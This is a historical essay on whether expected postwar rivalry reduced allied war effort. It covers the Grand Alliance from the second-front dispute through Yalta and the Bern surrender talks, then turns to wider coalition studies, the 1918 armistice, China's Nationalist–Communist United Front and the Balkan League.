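Stalin wanted a second front in western Europe to draw German divisions away from the Soviet Union. In August 1942 Churchill flew to Moscow to explain why there would be none that year. The visit was awkward because, as Folly recalls in *Seeking Comradeship in the "Ogre's Den"*, Churchill had by his own account tried to strangle the Soviet state at birth. In the spring of 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt put the landing off again, until 1944. In *Marshal Stalin to President Roosevelt*, Stalin protested that they had decided this without the Soviet government and had left an army that "has made so many sacrifices" without the support it expected.

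The Soviet Union recalled its ambassadors from London and Washington. According to the Army history on ibiblio, some fleeting evidence suggests the Soviets even considered a separate peace with Germany that summer.

According to Overy (2024), in *D-Day 80th anniversary*, the Western Allies delayed because they had to cross the sea, their troops were inexperienced, and a failed landing would have ruled out another attempt before 1945. The British and Americans also disagreed about strategy, with Churchill preferring to attack through the Mediterranean. Almost nine million Soviet soldiers and airmen died in the war, however, and from Moscow the delay could easily look like Truman's proposal of 1941 put into practice, with the Western powers waiting while Germans and Russians killed one another.

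They also lacked equipment. In August 1943 Marshall told British and American commanders that in many cases only the shortage of landing craft was limiting their operations, according to minutes published by the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The planners also had to find a way to supply an army without a port, and eventually used artificial harbours. Citino, in *Soviets and the Second Front*, doubts that the fighting in Italy delayed the invasion much, because the ships it used were a "drop in the bucket" compared with what Normandy required.

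In 1980 John Grigg and Walter Dunn each argued that the Allies could have invaded France in 1943, and that waiting postponed Germany's defeat by at least a year. One reviewer placed Grigg in "Cloud Cuckoo Land", though HistoryNet considers the case reasonable. The International Churchill Society (2013) replies that the Allies had less than ten months to assemble an army in England before the autumn storms of 1943. Even if Grigg and Dunn are right, they show that the Western Allies made a strategic mistake, not that they deliberately left the Soviet Union to take heavy losses.

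Concern about the postwar order was a reason to land sooner. At Quebec in August 1943, Roosevelt said he wanted Western troops to be ready to reach Berlin as soon as the Russians did. Handy wanted to cut aid to the Soviet Union partly to equip an invasion force. Overy thinks the Americans came to see the second front as politically essential, because without it communism might spread further in western Europe. If an ally expected its share of Europe to depend on where its armies stood, it had a reason to fight harder, as in the earlier model in which allies divide the prize according to what each contributes.

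Churchill's preference for the Mediterranean is the hardest to judge, since an advance from Italy might have brought British troops into central Europe ahead of the Red Army. Overy suggests a simpler motive, Churchill's fear of another disastrous landing like Gallipoli in 1915. For most of the war the two Western powers did leave the Red Army to do the larger share of the fighting on land, but that may have been free-riding rather than rivalry.

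Mistrust led the British and Americans to deceive Stalin. The historian Max Hastings told Laurence Rees in *The West's promised 1943 D-Day* that they kept encouraging Stalin to hope for an early landing because they feared he might otherwise make a separate peace with Germany. Stalin was not entirely deceived, since he had received a detailed secret report of their discussions, and Hastings thinks some of his fury was a show.

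The Soviets also turned down help. During the siege of Stalingrad the Americans offered to send heavy bombers with their crews to the Caucasus. The Soviets wanted the aircraft without the men, and Marshall refused because the bombers would have stood idle while Soviet crews learned to fly them, so the alliance lost some air power. Stalin also refused to let an American general survey Siberian airfields for a possible war against Japan. The Soviet Union was then at peace with Japan and had good reason not to provoke it, but the Soviet response to the Caucasus offer is harder to explain without a dislike of foreign troops on Soviet soil.

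The quarrel over the second front eased once the promise to open it became specific. At the Moscow Conference in October 1943, Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov formally took note of the plan to invade northern France in spring 1944 and said he hoped it would happen on time, according to the Office of the Historian at the US State Department. The Western Allies landed on 6 June. Later that month the Red Army began a huge offensive in Belorussia, as Stalin had promised, and Germany had to fight both offensives at once. This was probably the alliance's best-coordinated moment, and by then all three governments had been planning for the peace for more than a year.

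### The atomic secret

Expected postwar competition interrupted atomic cooperation even between Britain and the United States. In January 1943 American officials stopped sharing much of their research, partly because they suspected that the British wanted it for their own industry after the war. Roosevelt and Churchill settled the matter in the Quebec Agreement, which they signed on 19 August 1943, as the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records. Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it on anyone else or sharing information about it with others. Churchill let the president decide what commercial benefit Britain should have. British scientists then joined the American project.

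This is good evidence for agreeing on the spoils in advance. A dispute over the spoils held up joint work for about seven months, until an agreement about them restarted it. But Britain was much weaker than the United States and had to accept whatever terms Washington thought fair, so the case is weak evidence of how two equal rivals would settle.

The agreement left Stalin out. Niels Bohr, a physicist who had escaped from occupied Denmark and advised the project, feared an atomic arms race after the war. He proposed telling the Soviet Union that the project existed, without technical details, before anyone had a working bomb. The allies could then discuss international control while they still needed one another. Like Forethought, Bohr thought the best time for a bargain was before one side had the decisive technology.

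Bohr put the idea to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt in August. In September the two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and rejected it in a secret memorandum. They also agreed that their countries would go on developing atomic energy together after Japan's defeat, and ordered enquiries to ensure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* reproduces the memorandum ("Tube Alloys" was the project's British code name). Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, later had to ask the British for a copy, which Churchill sent in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

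Some of Roosevelt's advisers were unhappy. In *Bush's Memo of Conference*, Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, described a White House meeting at which he and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, spoke of Bohr's value to the project and mentioned that Bohr had declined an invitation to the Soviet Union. A few days later, in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (Atomic Archive, 1944), Bush complained that Roosevelt had made a postwar bargain with Churchill without consulting the Americans who had studied the question, and had thought it "only part way through".

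The need to keep the bomb secret from Germany cannot explain why the memorandum singles out the Russians, or why the arrangement was to last beyond Japan's defeat. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (1944) interprets the arrangement as an attempt to keep nuclear weapons in American and British hands. No other episode of the alliance has a clearer postwar motive.

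Even so, the secrecy did almost no harm to the war effort. The Soviet Union had little industry to spare for building a bomb by 1945, and knowing about the American one would hardly have made the Red Army fight harder. The damage came later and is difficult to measure. Stalin knew from Soviet spies that his allies were hiding the project from him. When Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to him at Potsdam in July 1945, the United States had already tested it. The United States proposed international control in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Stalin might have rejected Bohr's approach too, but the two sides would at least have bargained before one of them had the bomb.

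### Warsaw

On 1 August 1944 the Home Army, the main Polish resistance force, rose against the Germans in Warsaw as the Red Army approached. The Home Army was loyal to the Polish government in exile in London and wanted to free the capital before Soviet troops could install Polish communists there. The expected rivalry over postwar Poland therefore influenced when the Home Army rose, and it also gave Stalin a reason to let the rising fail.

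Soviet forces halted outside Warsaw. They had advanced hundreds of kilometres that summer, and German tanks had counterattacked east of the city, so a pause made military sense. But Stalin chose to prolong it. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Allied Responses to the Warsaw Uprising of 1944*, Marshal Georgy Zhukov approved a plan to resume the advance, but Stalin rejected it and sent more resources to the Baltic and the Balkans. That decision also had military advantages. Romania changed sides in late August, and Germany lost its main source of natural oil.

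Stalin's refusal to help from the air is harder to defend. On 9 August he promised the Polish prime minister, Stanisław Mikołajczyk, that a Soviet officer would parachute into Warsaw to arrange supply drops. Harriman and Abel (1975) write in *Stalin's Promise to Mikolajczyk* that "nothing more was heard" of this promise. Soviet forces held six airfields in Poland, one of them a 26-minute flight from the city, while British aircraft had to fly from Italy. The Americans wanted to land on Soviet bases after dropping supplies, but the Soviet government refused.

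Averell Harriman, the American ambassador, argued that the Poles were killing Germans and that helping them served "the common cause", according to a telegram published by the Office of the Historian. Two days later Molotov told Harriman and Kerr that the people behind an "adventurist" operation were trying to shift the blame onto Moscow, according to his diary in the LSE collection (1944). In early September Churchill warned Roosevelt of a "far-reaching effect on future relations with Russia" (*Prime Minister Churchill to President Roosevelt*, 1944).

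Moscow gave way after six weeks. Harriman (1944), in *Québec Conference 1944 (OCTAGON)*, reported that Molotov had approved an American flight, and that a Soviet staff officer had said the Red Army had nothing planned. Soviet aircraft did drop some supplies in the following days. By the time the American bombers arrived on 18 September, the insurgents held so little ground that most of the containers fell to the Germans. The Germans had killed well over 100,000 civilians by the time the Home Army surrendered on 2 October.

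Studium Polski Podziemnej (2014), an archive of the Polish underground in London, holds that Stalin intended the rising to fail. The evidence on the halt on the ground is consistent with either explanation. But lending an airfield would have required very little of the Red Army, so the refusal is the strongest example of an ally deliberately withholding help for political reasons. The refusal probably did not prolong the war against Germany by much, because lightly armed insurgents could not have held Warsaw for long without a ground offensive. The victims belonged to a smaller ally whose independence was an obstacle for Stalin.

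In late August Churchill wanted to send Stalin a stronger joint appeal, but Roosevelt declined to join him, saying that it would not help the longer-term prospects of the war. Roosevelt hoped to use Soviet bases in the Far East against Japan. He therefore tolerated what Stalin was doing to shape the postwar peace, because he wanted Soviet help in the common war.

### Dividing the Balkans

Churchill travelled to Moscow again in October 1944 and proposed a division of influence in the Balkans. According to the International Churchill Society, he wrote the percentages on a half-sheet of paper, and Stalin ticked it. Moscow would have 90 percent of the say in Romania and 75 percent in Bulgaria, and Britain would have 90 percent in Greece. They would have equal say in Yugoslavia and Hungary.

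The British minutes, in the Wilson Center's *Record of Meeting at the Kremlin, Moscow, 9 October 1944* (1944), describe the bargain more vaguely. Churchill advised against the phrase "dividing into spheres" because it might shock the Americans. Stalin complained that Roosevelt, in a message about the talks, had claimed too many rights for the United States.

Molotov reopened the figures the next day. He told Anthony Eden that the Red Army had lost many men in Hungary and "would not understand" an equal division, according to LSE's *Record of Meeting at the Kremlin* (1944). They settled on 80 percent for Moscow in Hungary and Bulgaria, a division based on contribution, as measured by casualties.

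Historians disagree about how much the bargain mattered. According to *When Stalin and Churchill Divided Europe*, David Carlton considers it an informal deal that gave Churchill what he most wanted, a free hand in Greece, while Gabriel Kolko and Geoffrey Roberts think others have overrated it. When British troops fought Greek communists in Athens that December, Stalin did not intervene, and the International Churchill Society counts this as keeping his word. But *Churchill returns to Moscow* points out that Stalin may already have decided to leave Greece alone. It also suggests that the bargain did harm, because Churchill had traded countries so casually that Stalin had reason to treat British talk of freedom in eastern Europe as propaganda.

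Even with the agreement, Greece drew British troops away from the war against Germany. In the winter of 1944–45, while its armies in Italy were short of men, Britain sent tens of thousands of soldiers to Greece, where they fought a resistance movement that had until recently been fighting the Germans. Without the agreement, Britain might have feared Soviet support for that movement and sent even more.

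### What Yalta bought

The Allies made their most explicit trade of spoils for military effort at Yalta, in the Crimea, in February 1945. The Soviet Union promised to attack Japan two or three months after Germany's surrender. In return, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that it would get southern Sakhalin and the Kuril Islands from Japan, and that Outer Mongolia would stay outside Chinese control. They also granted it a naval base at Port Arthur and special rights in the port of Dairen and on Manchuria's railways. The text in *Malta & Crimea Conferences (ARGONAUT)* describes several of these gains as the return of what Russia had lost after Japan's "treacherous attack" in 1904.

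A settlement is easier to reach when an absent party has to make the concessions, and much of what the Soviet Union was promised had to come from China. The terms on Mongolia, the ports and the railways required the consent of Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese leader, and Roosevelt undertook to obtain it, according to the Office of the Historian's *China*. Yet the agreement also promised that the victors would "unquestionably" fulfil the Soviet claims, as the National Diet Library's text (1945) shows.

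Burns's 1943 memo helps to explain why the Americans made concessions to Stalin in return for his help against Japan. Burns warned that the Pacific war would be immeasurably harder without Soviet friendship, and at the time of Yalta nobody had yet tested an atomic bomb. But Stalin may have been willing to fight Japan without the concessions. According to Citizendium's *Yalta Conference*, he had concluded by January 1944 that a war with Japan was in his country's interest. Some analysts therefore regard Stalin as the main winner at Yalta, while others think the agreement restrained a power already in a strong position.

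The Soviet Union attacked Japan on 9 August 1945, three months after Germany's surrender. By then some Americans no longer wanted its help. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, hoped that the atomic bomb would end the war before the Red Army could take much of Manchuria, while Stalin hurried to enter the war before Japan surrendered. Historians still argue about how far hopes like Byrnes's influenced the decision to use the bomb, but rivalry over Asia gave both powers a reason to finish the war sooner.

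At Yalta the leaders also agreed that Poland should have a broader government and free elections. Stalin's promise to enter the war against Japan had a deadline, and anyone could see whether he met it. The promise of "free" elections was much easier to evade, and the Red Army already occupied Poland. Polish communists controlled the vote, which was not held until January 1947.

### The surrender talks at Bern

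From February 1945, Allen Dulles, an American intelligence officer in Switzerland, was in contact with Germans who might surrender their army in Italy. The Americans told Moscow about the contacts but refused to let Soviet officers attend the meetings near Bern. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Operation Sunrise Crossword* reproduces the quarrel that followed.

On 29 March Stalin complained that the Germans had used the talks to move three divisions from Italy to the Soviet front. Five days later he passed on a more serious charge, that the German commander Albert Kesselring would let the Western armies advance in exchange for easier peace terms. Roosevelt replied that nobody had negotiated anything at Bern. He wrote that the last of the three divisions had started to leave around 25 February, more than two weeks before anyone heard of a possible surrender, and that the Germans were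 probably trying to divide the allies. He also expressed "bitter resentment" towards Stalin's informers.

Roosevelt's dates were slightly oversimplified. According to the CIA's *Memoranda for President Sunrise*, American intelligence had told him on 9 February that a German consul had just returned from a meeting with Kesselring. The CIA's account places that report at the start of the contacts that led to the surrender. But an early contact does not show that there was a secret bargain, and no evidence of one has emerged.

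Stalin's suspicion had some basis. He wrote on 7 April that Germany kept 147 divisions in the east and fought desperately for an obscure railway station in Czechoslovakia while giving up Mannheim and Kassel without resistance. But German soldiers had an obvious reason to prefer Western captivity, which could explain their behaviour without a secret deal. Stalin also proposed a sensible rule that any ally that asked to attend surrender talks could do so. The Americans could have accepted it without giving up much. They said that the first contacts were preliminary and that delay would lead to more deaths.

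Neither side reduced its effort. The Western Allies attacked in Italy on 9 April, and the Germans there stopped fighting on 2 May after signing a surrender at Caserta with a Soviet general present. The affair damaged trust just as the allies were about to meet in the middle of Germany.

### What held

Roosevelt increased aid to the Soviet Union once it began to win, although Truman's advice would have had him reduce it. The Americans sent 2.5 million long tons of cargo from the Western Hemisphere in 1942, when Soviet defeat seemed possible, and 4.8 million in 1943, when the Red Army took the initiative. Better shipping and higher production made the increase possible, but Washington still had to decide who would receive the goods. According to the Army history on ibiblio, the Soviet Union had priority over every other ally and sometimes over American forces. Officers who wanted to demand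 information in return could not, because the White House forbade using Lend-Lease, the American aid programme, as a bargaining tool.

American deliveries to the Soviet Union continued as victory came closer. According to the Wilson Center, the Soviet minister Anastas Mikoyan counted $5.4 billion worth of American goods up to 1 May 1944. The National WWII Museum's *Lend-Lease to the Eastern Front* reports that the total eventually exceeded $11 billion, including 400,000 vehicles and 14,000 aircraft. The two counts may not match exactly, but they imply that about half of the aid by value came after 1 May 1944, when the Red Army was advancing into Europe.

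Soviet official history played this help down, but Soviet leaders gave it more credit in private. Nikita Khrushchev recalled Stalin admitting that the country could not have coped with Germany alone, and in 1963 hidden microphones recorded Zhukov agreeing that it could not have continued the war without aid, according to Weapons and Warfare. Reynolds (2021), in *How the Second World War was won*, warns that national memories of the war remain highly selective. The Soviet Union lost far more lives than the United States, which had good reasons to keep the Soviet army fighting. Roosevelt gave the aid even though it also made a likely future rival much stronger.

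The demand for unconditional surrender, which Roosevelt announced at Casablanca in January 1943, gave each ally some assurance that the others would not strike a private deal. It had other purposes too, and the biographer Robert Sherwood attributed its timing to an uproar over American dealings with French officials who had served the pro-German Vichy regime (International Churchill Society, 2015). Stalin was still suspicious in 1943 and 1945, but the promise gave Roosevelt a clear standard to cite in reply, and none of the three allies made a separate peace.

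British, American and Soviet diplomats agreed on occupation zones for Germany in 1944, well before their armies met. This agreement probably did more than any other to prevent a clash. Dwight Eisenhower, the Western commander, left Berlin to the Red Army partly because the surrounding region would be in the Soviet zone no matter who captured it. Western troops ended the war deep inside that zone. Churchill wanted to keep them there as leverage, but Truman withdrew them in July 1945, and American and British garrisons then moved into their sectors of Berlin.

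Stalin trusted the agreement less. He told Eisenhower on 1 April 1945 that Berlin had lost its strategic importance, while setting two of his marshals to race each other there. Some of the haste came from fear that the Western armies would arrive first. About 80,000 Soviet soldiers died in the Berlin operation, and here mistrust increased both the effort against Germany and the Soviet losses.

At Bretton Woods in July 1944, delegates from 44 countries agreed to create the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The Soviet delegation negotiated a large quota in the fund and signed the final document, but the Soviet government never ratified it. The institutions became part of the Western order that Ikenberry describes. They had no visible effect on how hard anyone fought, and they did not bind the Soviet Union, the rival whose restraint mattered most.

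### From victory to the Truman Doctrine

Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. The next day his adviser Harry Hopkins wrote to Stalin that Russia had "lost her greatest friend in America" (Hopkins 1945, *Mr. Harry L. Hopkins, Adviser and Assistant to the President*). Germany surrendered on 8 May. Three days later Truman, now president, approved a cut in Lend-Lease to the Soviet Union, and officials applied it so strictly that they recalled ships already at sea. Truman quickly reversed the recall and kept sending supplies for the Soviet Union's coming war against Japan. Stalin complained to Hopkins that the manner of the cut had been brutal. But Congress had intended the programme only for wartime, and Britain lost its aid just as abruptly after Japan's defeat.

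That same month Churchill's military planners finished a study called Operation Unthinkable. They imagined 47 British and American divisions attacking the Red Army on 1 July 1945, with support from rearmed German troops. The aim was to impose the Western powers' will on the Soviet Union and secure a fair deal for Poland. The British chiefs of staff concluded that the Western powers could not win quickly and would face heavy odds in a long war. Churchill then asked how Britain could defend itself. He had ordered the study only when Germany was close to surrender, and nothing suggests that he held troops back from the war to prepare for an attack on the Soviet Union.

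The allies next quarrelled over Poland, German reparations, Iran and the Turkish straits. In February 1947 Britain told Washington that it could no longer afford to support the Greek government against communist insurgents. On 12 March Truman asked Congress for 400 million dollars for Greece and Turkey and declared that the United States should support free peoples who resisted subjugation. The Truman Doctrine, as this policy became known, came less than two years after Germany's defeat, well within the five years of calm that the Foreign Office had predicted.

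Historians have long disagreed about why the alliance collapsed. Early Western accounts mostly blamed Soviet expansion. Revisionists, Kolko among them, put more blame on American economic ambitions, and many later historians have stressed how each side's search for security alarmed the other. In all of these accounts, the wartime partners had real conflicts of interest that more courtesy could not have removed.

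### How much effort rivalry cost

The allies demonstrably withheld only a little effort because of the postwar order. The clearest losses are the refusal of airfields during the Warsaw Rising, the British troops sent to Greece, the American bombers that never went to the Caucasus, and the months of lost cooperation between British and American atomic scientists. These can't be added up precisely, but they amount to perhaps a few percent of the three powers' effort against Germany, far less than the cut of almost two-thirds in the basic contest model. The estimate would be much higher if the delay of the second front had been a political choice, but the evidence points to caution, shortages and free-riding.

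The view that a grave threat overrides rivalry therefore fits this alliance best. The timing supports it, since the Warsaw uprising, the percentages agreement and the Bern talks all came in August 1944 or later, when Germany was clearly losing. In the more dangerous years before that, the worst quarrels were about how to fight. Mistaken optimism may also have helped, because officials who expected years of calm after the war had less reason to hold back than if they had foreseen the rivalry of 1947.

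The alliance was an easy test in one respect. The Soviet Union was fighting for survival on its own territory and could not have contributed much less to the war. Both it and the United States also came out of the war with larger armies and more influence than they had before it, so neither had to give up power for the common cause.

Most of the harm from the allies' rivalry came in the peace after the war, and some of it fell on people who had no part in the negotiations, above all the Poles. The allies' agreements worked where they covered something visible, such as a zone boundary or a date for attacking Japan, and failed where they relied on one power's good faith in a country that its army occupied. Bohr's proposal tried to settle the most dangerous question, control of atomic weapons, while the war still gave the allies a reason to bargain. Roosevelt and Churchill rejected it at Hyde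 Park, and within five years the Soviet Union had tested its own atomic bomb.

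## How other winning coalitions fared

Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union became enemies after 1945, but they never fought a declared war against each other. Phillips and Wolford (2021), in *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, count 26 coalitions that have won wars since 1815. In 12 of them, at least two members later went to war with each other. Such coalitions are common in war, and Wolford, in *The Politics of Military Coalitions*, calls military cooperation "ubiquitous in international politics".

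In 12 of the 26 coalitions, or 46 percent, at least one pair of members fought each other. The chance that any given pair of allies will fight can be much lower, because a large coalition contains many pairs. A coalition of five has ten pairs, and if each pair independently had only a 6 percent chance of going to war, at least one pair would do so in 46 percent of such coalitions.

A later war may also have little to do with the shared victory. Italy and Japan were on the winning side in 1918 and fought Britain and the United States a generation later. Chinese troops fought Americans in Korea five years after both countries had helped to defeat Japan, but by then a revolution had replaced China's government. Neighbours and great powers fight each other fairly often, so the figure would be more informative if compared with the same figure for similar states that had never been partners.

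Davis drew a much more optimistic conclusion from the great-power coalitions that won wars between 1814 and 1945. Of the five, only the coalition against Hitler clearly ended with its members seeking allies against each other. The powers that defeated Napoleon renewed their alliance in 1815 and admitted France in 1818, and their cooperation lasted in some form until the Crimean War. Britain, France and Austria signed a treaty in 1856 to defend the settlement they had just imposed on Russia. Britain and France quarrelled over German reparations after 1918, but Britain did nothing to oppose the French occupation of the Ruhr in 1923.

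How to classify the fifth case depends on the definition used. Austria and Prussia defeated Denmark together in 1864 and fought each other two years later. Davis does not count this as a quarrel over spoils, because the allies had divided the conquered duchies between them and their real dispute was over who would unite Germany. That is a fair account of the cause, but Austria still had to fight a recent ally. The case also gives little evidence about wartime effort, because two great powers could beat Denmark easily even if each held something back.

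Davis also finds that alliances usually decay over years or decades, so even allies who foresee the decay have less reason to hold back during the war.

### Why some winners fight each other

Wolford (2017) had already studied peace among the victors in *The Problem of Shared Victory*. Phillips and Wolford analyse a commitment problem caused by shifting power. Two victors can agree on a division that suits both today, but if one is growing stronger, it will later be able to demand more and cannot credibly promise not to.

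An example with invented figures shows how this can lead to war. Victors A and B hold spoils worth 100. If they fought, each would lose 10 and the winner would take all the spoils. Today they are equally strong, so fighting is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to A. Later, A's chance of winning will fall to 20 percent. Fighting will then be worth 80 − 10 = 70 to B. B will accept no less than that, which leaves A with 30 at most. A therefore does better by attacking now, even though the war wastes 20 and B would promise A 45 to prevent it.

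If A's chance of winning were going to fall only to 40 percent, B could later demand at most 50 percent of the spoils, and A would have no reason to attack. In this example, war breaks out if A's chance will fall by more than 20 percentage points, because war would use up 20 percent of the spoils.

Now suppose the defeated enemy is still strong and would have a 10 percent chance of taking everything if the victors fought each other. Attacking today is worth 0.9 × 50 − 10 = 35 to A. When B is stronger, fighting will be worth 0.9 × 80 − 10 = 62 to B, so A can expect to keep up to 38 without a war. Peace is now better for A, even though B is gaining strength just as fast as before. If the enemy's chance were 20 percent, A would attack only if its chance of winning were about to fall by more than 50 percentage points.

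Phillips and Wolford find the same pattern in the historical data. Wars between former partners are more likely when power shifts within the coalition, but only if the defeated side is not too powerful. This supports Riker's pessimism about total victory without relying on his assumption that politics is zero-sum.

Expected rivalry also gives an ally a motive to leave the enemy partly intact. Tsar Alexander opposed dismembering France after Napoleon's defeat. Davis writes that the tsar valued a remaining French threat because it would discourage Prussia and Austria from pursuing independent policies in central Europe. France was weak enough by then for this to be fairly safe. An ally that reasoned the same way about a more dangerous enemy could endanger everyone.

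### The armistice of 1918

Whether allies fight each other after a victory is a separate question from how hard they fought the enemy. Learning whether expected rivalry changed their joint effort requires looking at decisions they made during the war.

Scott Wolford, a political scientist who worked on several of these studies, sees such a decision at the end of the First World War. In October 1918 Germany asked for an armistice. Its army was retreating with no reserves left, and Allied generals had begun planning an advance on Berlin. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, had insisted in 1916 on fighting to a "knockout". Yet in November Britain and France accepted an armistice that left Germany unconquered.

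In *The First World War ended with a whimper, not a bang* (The Monkey Cage, 2018), Wolford argues that Britain and France stopped fighting in 1918 instead of invading Germany partly because the United States was growing more powerful. They already depended on American money, and an invasion would have relied more heavily on American troops. President Woodrow Wilson would then have had a larger say in the peace, and he wanted a world order with less room for European empires. By stopping in 1918, Britain and France could still claim most of the credit for the victory, and with it reparations and Germany's colonies.

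Suppose, again with invented numbers, that total victory is worth 100 and an armistice 80, and that each side's share of the gains reflects its part in the fighting. Britain and France can claim 60 percent of the gains now, but only 45 percent after another year in which American armies do more of the fighting. An armistice gives them 0.6 × 80 = 48, while total victory gives them 45, before subtracting the losses from another year of war. For the United States, the armistice is worth 32 and total victory 55. The partner whose share is growing therefore wants to fight on, while the others want to stop.

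Britain and France behaved roughly as this model predicts, but the United States did not. Wilson spent weeks negotiating with Germany over the armistice, even though a longer war would have increased American influence. He had reasons that a model of shares leaves out. Germany had agreed to put a civilian government in charge, and he trusted it more than the Kaiser or the generals.

The British also had military reasons to stop. Douglas Haig, who commanded the British army in France, thought the Germans were not yet beaten and knew that winter and longer supply lines would slow the advance. He asked why more lives should be lost if the Germans were ready for peace. The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, credits Haig with helping to end the war sooner than the politicians expected. *1918 revisited* (Stevenson 2005), a study based on German, French and British documents, also gives weight to the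 tensions between Washington, London and Paris. Fear of American power was probably one reason among several, and it is hard to tell whether Britain and France would have fought on without it.

If expected rivalry did decide when the allies stopped fighting, the consequences were serious. The French marshal Ferdinand Foch dismissed the peace treaty as "an armistice for 20 years", and Germany was at war with Britain and France again in 1939. Until the autumn of 1918, however, the allies had fought as hard as almost any states in history. On this account, expected rivalry affected when they stopped but had little effect on how hard they fought before then.

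Britain faced a similar prospect in 1944, when American forces were growing and its own share of the fighting was shrinking, but it fought on until Germany surrendered. Hitler offered no terms Britain could have accepted, and the Allied demand for unconditional surrender made it awkward to seek any. An ally that wants to stop early can do so only if the enemy is willing to make a tolerable peace.

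### When states desert their partners

Leaving the war is the most extreme way for a state to reduce its effort. In *Exiting the Coalition* (2016), Alex Weisiger found that states tend to abandon their partners when they are fighting alone or when the coalition is losing.

Romania's conduct in the First World War fits this closely. After revolution took Russia out of the war, Romania was cut off from its remaining allies and made peace with Germany and Austria-Hungary in May 1918. It declared war again on 10 November, one day before the armistice in the west, in time to claim a place among the victors.

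Fear of defeat and isolation probably matters more in desertion than fear of one's partners. If expected rivalry were the main reason, allies would probably leave when the enemy was nearly beaten and the quarrel over the spoils was close, but Weisiger's finding points the other way. Desertion is an imperfect test of the effect of expected rivalry, though, because a state that wants part of the spoils has to be in the war when it ends, as Romania's return shows. Expected rivalry could instead lead such a state to keep its army out of the hardest fighting while formally remaining in the alliance.

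Even some deserters are exceptions. In 1866 Prussia and Italy fought Austria together. After winning at Königgrätz, Prussia agreed preliminary peace terms with Austria in July without waiting for Italy, which had hoped to conquer more territory. Prussia had what it wanted, and further fighting would mostly have benefited Italy.

Min (2022), in *Speaking with one voice*, uses data on two centuries of interstate wars to argue that successes and failures in battle, and how evenly members share the fighting, affect when coalitions negotiate with the enemy. On Min's scale, a coalition scores 1 if one member does all the fighting and 0.5 if two members contribute equally. The median coalition scores 0.66, so its largest member supplies at least about two-thirds of the effort. An alliance led by two powers as evenly matched as the United States and China would be unusual.

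Min compares coalition warfare to a stag hunt. Hunters who have surrounded the stag are likely to continue the hunt, but they may also race each other to kill it and take the best meat. Near victory, expected rivalry can therefore both increase effort and misdirect it, much as it did when Stalin's marshals raced for Berlin.

The extent to which rivalry reduces effort in a typical war is harder to measure. *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* (2025) uses data on how international disputes escalated and ended to estimate how hard countries fight. Its premise is that free-riding and competition between partners make a coalition's power different from the sum of its members' power. The estimates suggest that a country's military effectiveness depends most on its population and economic characteristics, and less on regime type and geopolitical considerations. But the outcome of a dispute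 reveals little about why a country held back, so it is hard to separate rivalry from free-riding with estimates like these.

Free-riding alone can be substantial, particularly when a coalition has a strong leader. *Collective Deterrence* (Wolford, Landry and Galambos, 2026) models a great power and its partners facing a possible challenger. If the great power stands to do better in a war, the coalition deters the challenger more effectively, but the partners leave more of the work to the great power.

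### Nationalists and Communists against Japan

China offers much clearer evidence of damage during a war. The Nationalist government and the Communists had been fighting a civil war since 1927. In December 1936 two Nationalist generals seized their leader, Chiang Kai-shek, at Xi'an and demanded that he join the Communists against Japan. They released him after two weeks, and the two parties stopped fighting. Japan's full-scale invasion in July 1937 then led the parties to form an alliance known as the Second United Front.

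The Nationalists and Communists never merged their commands. The Communist New Fourth Army was formally part of the national army, but it took its orders from the Communist Party. It grew from about 10,000 men in 1937 to more than 290,000 ten years later. The Nationalists saw their partner gaining strength behind Japanese lines and ordered the New Fourth Army to move north of the Yangtze River.

In January 1941, about 80,000 Nationalist troops attacked the headquarters force of the Communist New Fourth Army as it moved through Anhui province. Within a week, about 7,000 of the force's 9,000 men were dead, captured or missing. The Nationalists lost more than 2,000 men. They captured the army's commander, Ye Ting, and its political chief died. The Nationalists and Communists blamed each other and hardly cooperated after that.

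This resembles the model of shifting power, except that the stronger partner struck before the common enemy was beaten. The attack involved a small part of either side's forces. A larger loss to the war against Japan came from the troops Chiang kept around the Communist base in the northwest, including some of his best-equipped units. Estimates of their number run to several hundred thousand, perhaps a tenth of the Nationalist armies, though some of them also guarded the Yellow River against the Japanese. Chiang reportedly called the Japanese a disease of the skin and the Communists a disease of the heart.

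Yet the Nationalists had already fought enormous battles at Shanghai and Wuhan, and by their own count they suffered more than three million military casualties in the war. The Communists mounted a large offensive in 1940 and then mostly avoided big battles, partly because Japanese reprisals had been so severe. After the United States entered the war in December 1941, both parties could expect the Americans to defeat Japan for them. That encouraged them to free-ride as well as to save strength for the civil war, and both motives led them to hold back against Japan.

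Having a common enemy in Japan limited the conflict between China's Nationalists and Communists. There were skirmishes and blockades, but all-out civil war resumed only in 1946, after Japan surrendered, and the Communists won it in 1949. Counts of wars between states leave this case out because one of the partners wasn't a state.

Rivalry weakened the alliance between China's Nationalists and Communists much more than it weakened the Grand Alliance. Only one party could govern China, so they could not simply divide control after victory, and they had already spent a decade trying to destroy each other. Japan was a mortal threat to both, so their rivalry is evidence against the view that a grave shared threat is enough to secure cooperation. From 1939, however, the front lines moved fairly little for several years, and total defeat seemed less imminent than it had in 1937.

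### The Balkan League

In 1912 Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro joined forces to drive the Ottoman Empire out of Europe. They all wanted Ottoman territory, and Bulgaria, Serbia and Greece had competing claims in Macedonia. Before the war, in a secret annex to their treaty of March 1912, Bulgaria and Serbia assigned most of Macedonia to Bulgaria and left a disputed zone in the northwest for the Russian tsar to award. Greece and Bulgaria signed an alliance without agreeing on a border.

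The war began in October, and within weeks the Ottomans had lost nearly all their European territory. Bulgaria fought the main Ottoman army in Thrace, near Constantinople. It also sent a division towards the port of Salonika, which the Greeks wanted too, but the Greeks got there about a day earlier. That division could have helped in Thrace, where the Bulgarian advance stalled soon afterwards.

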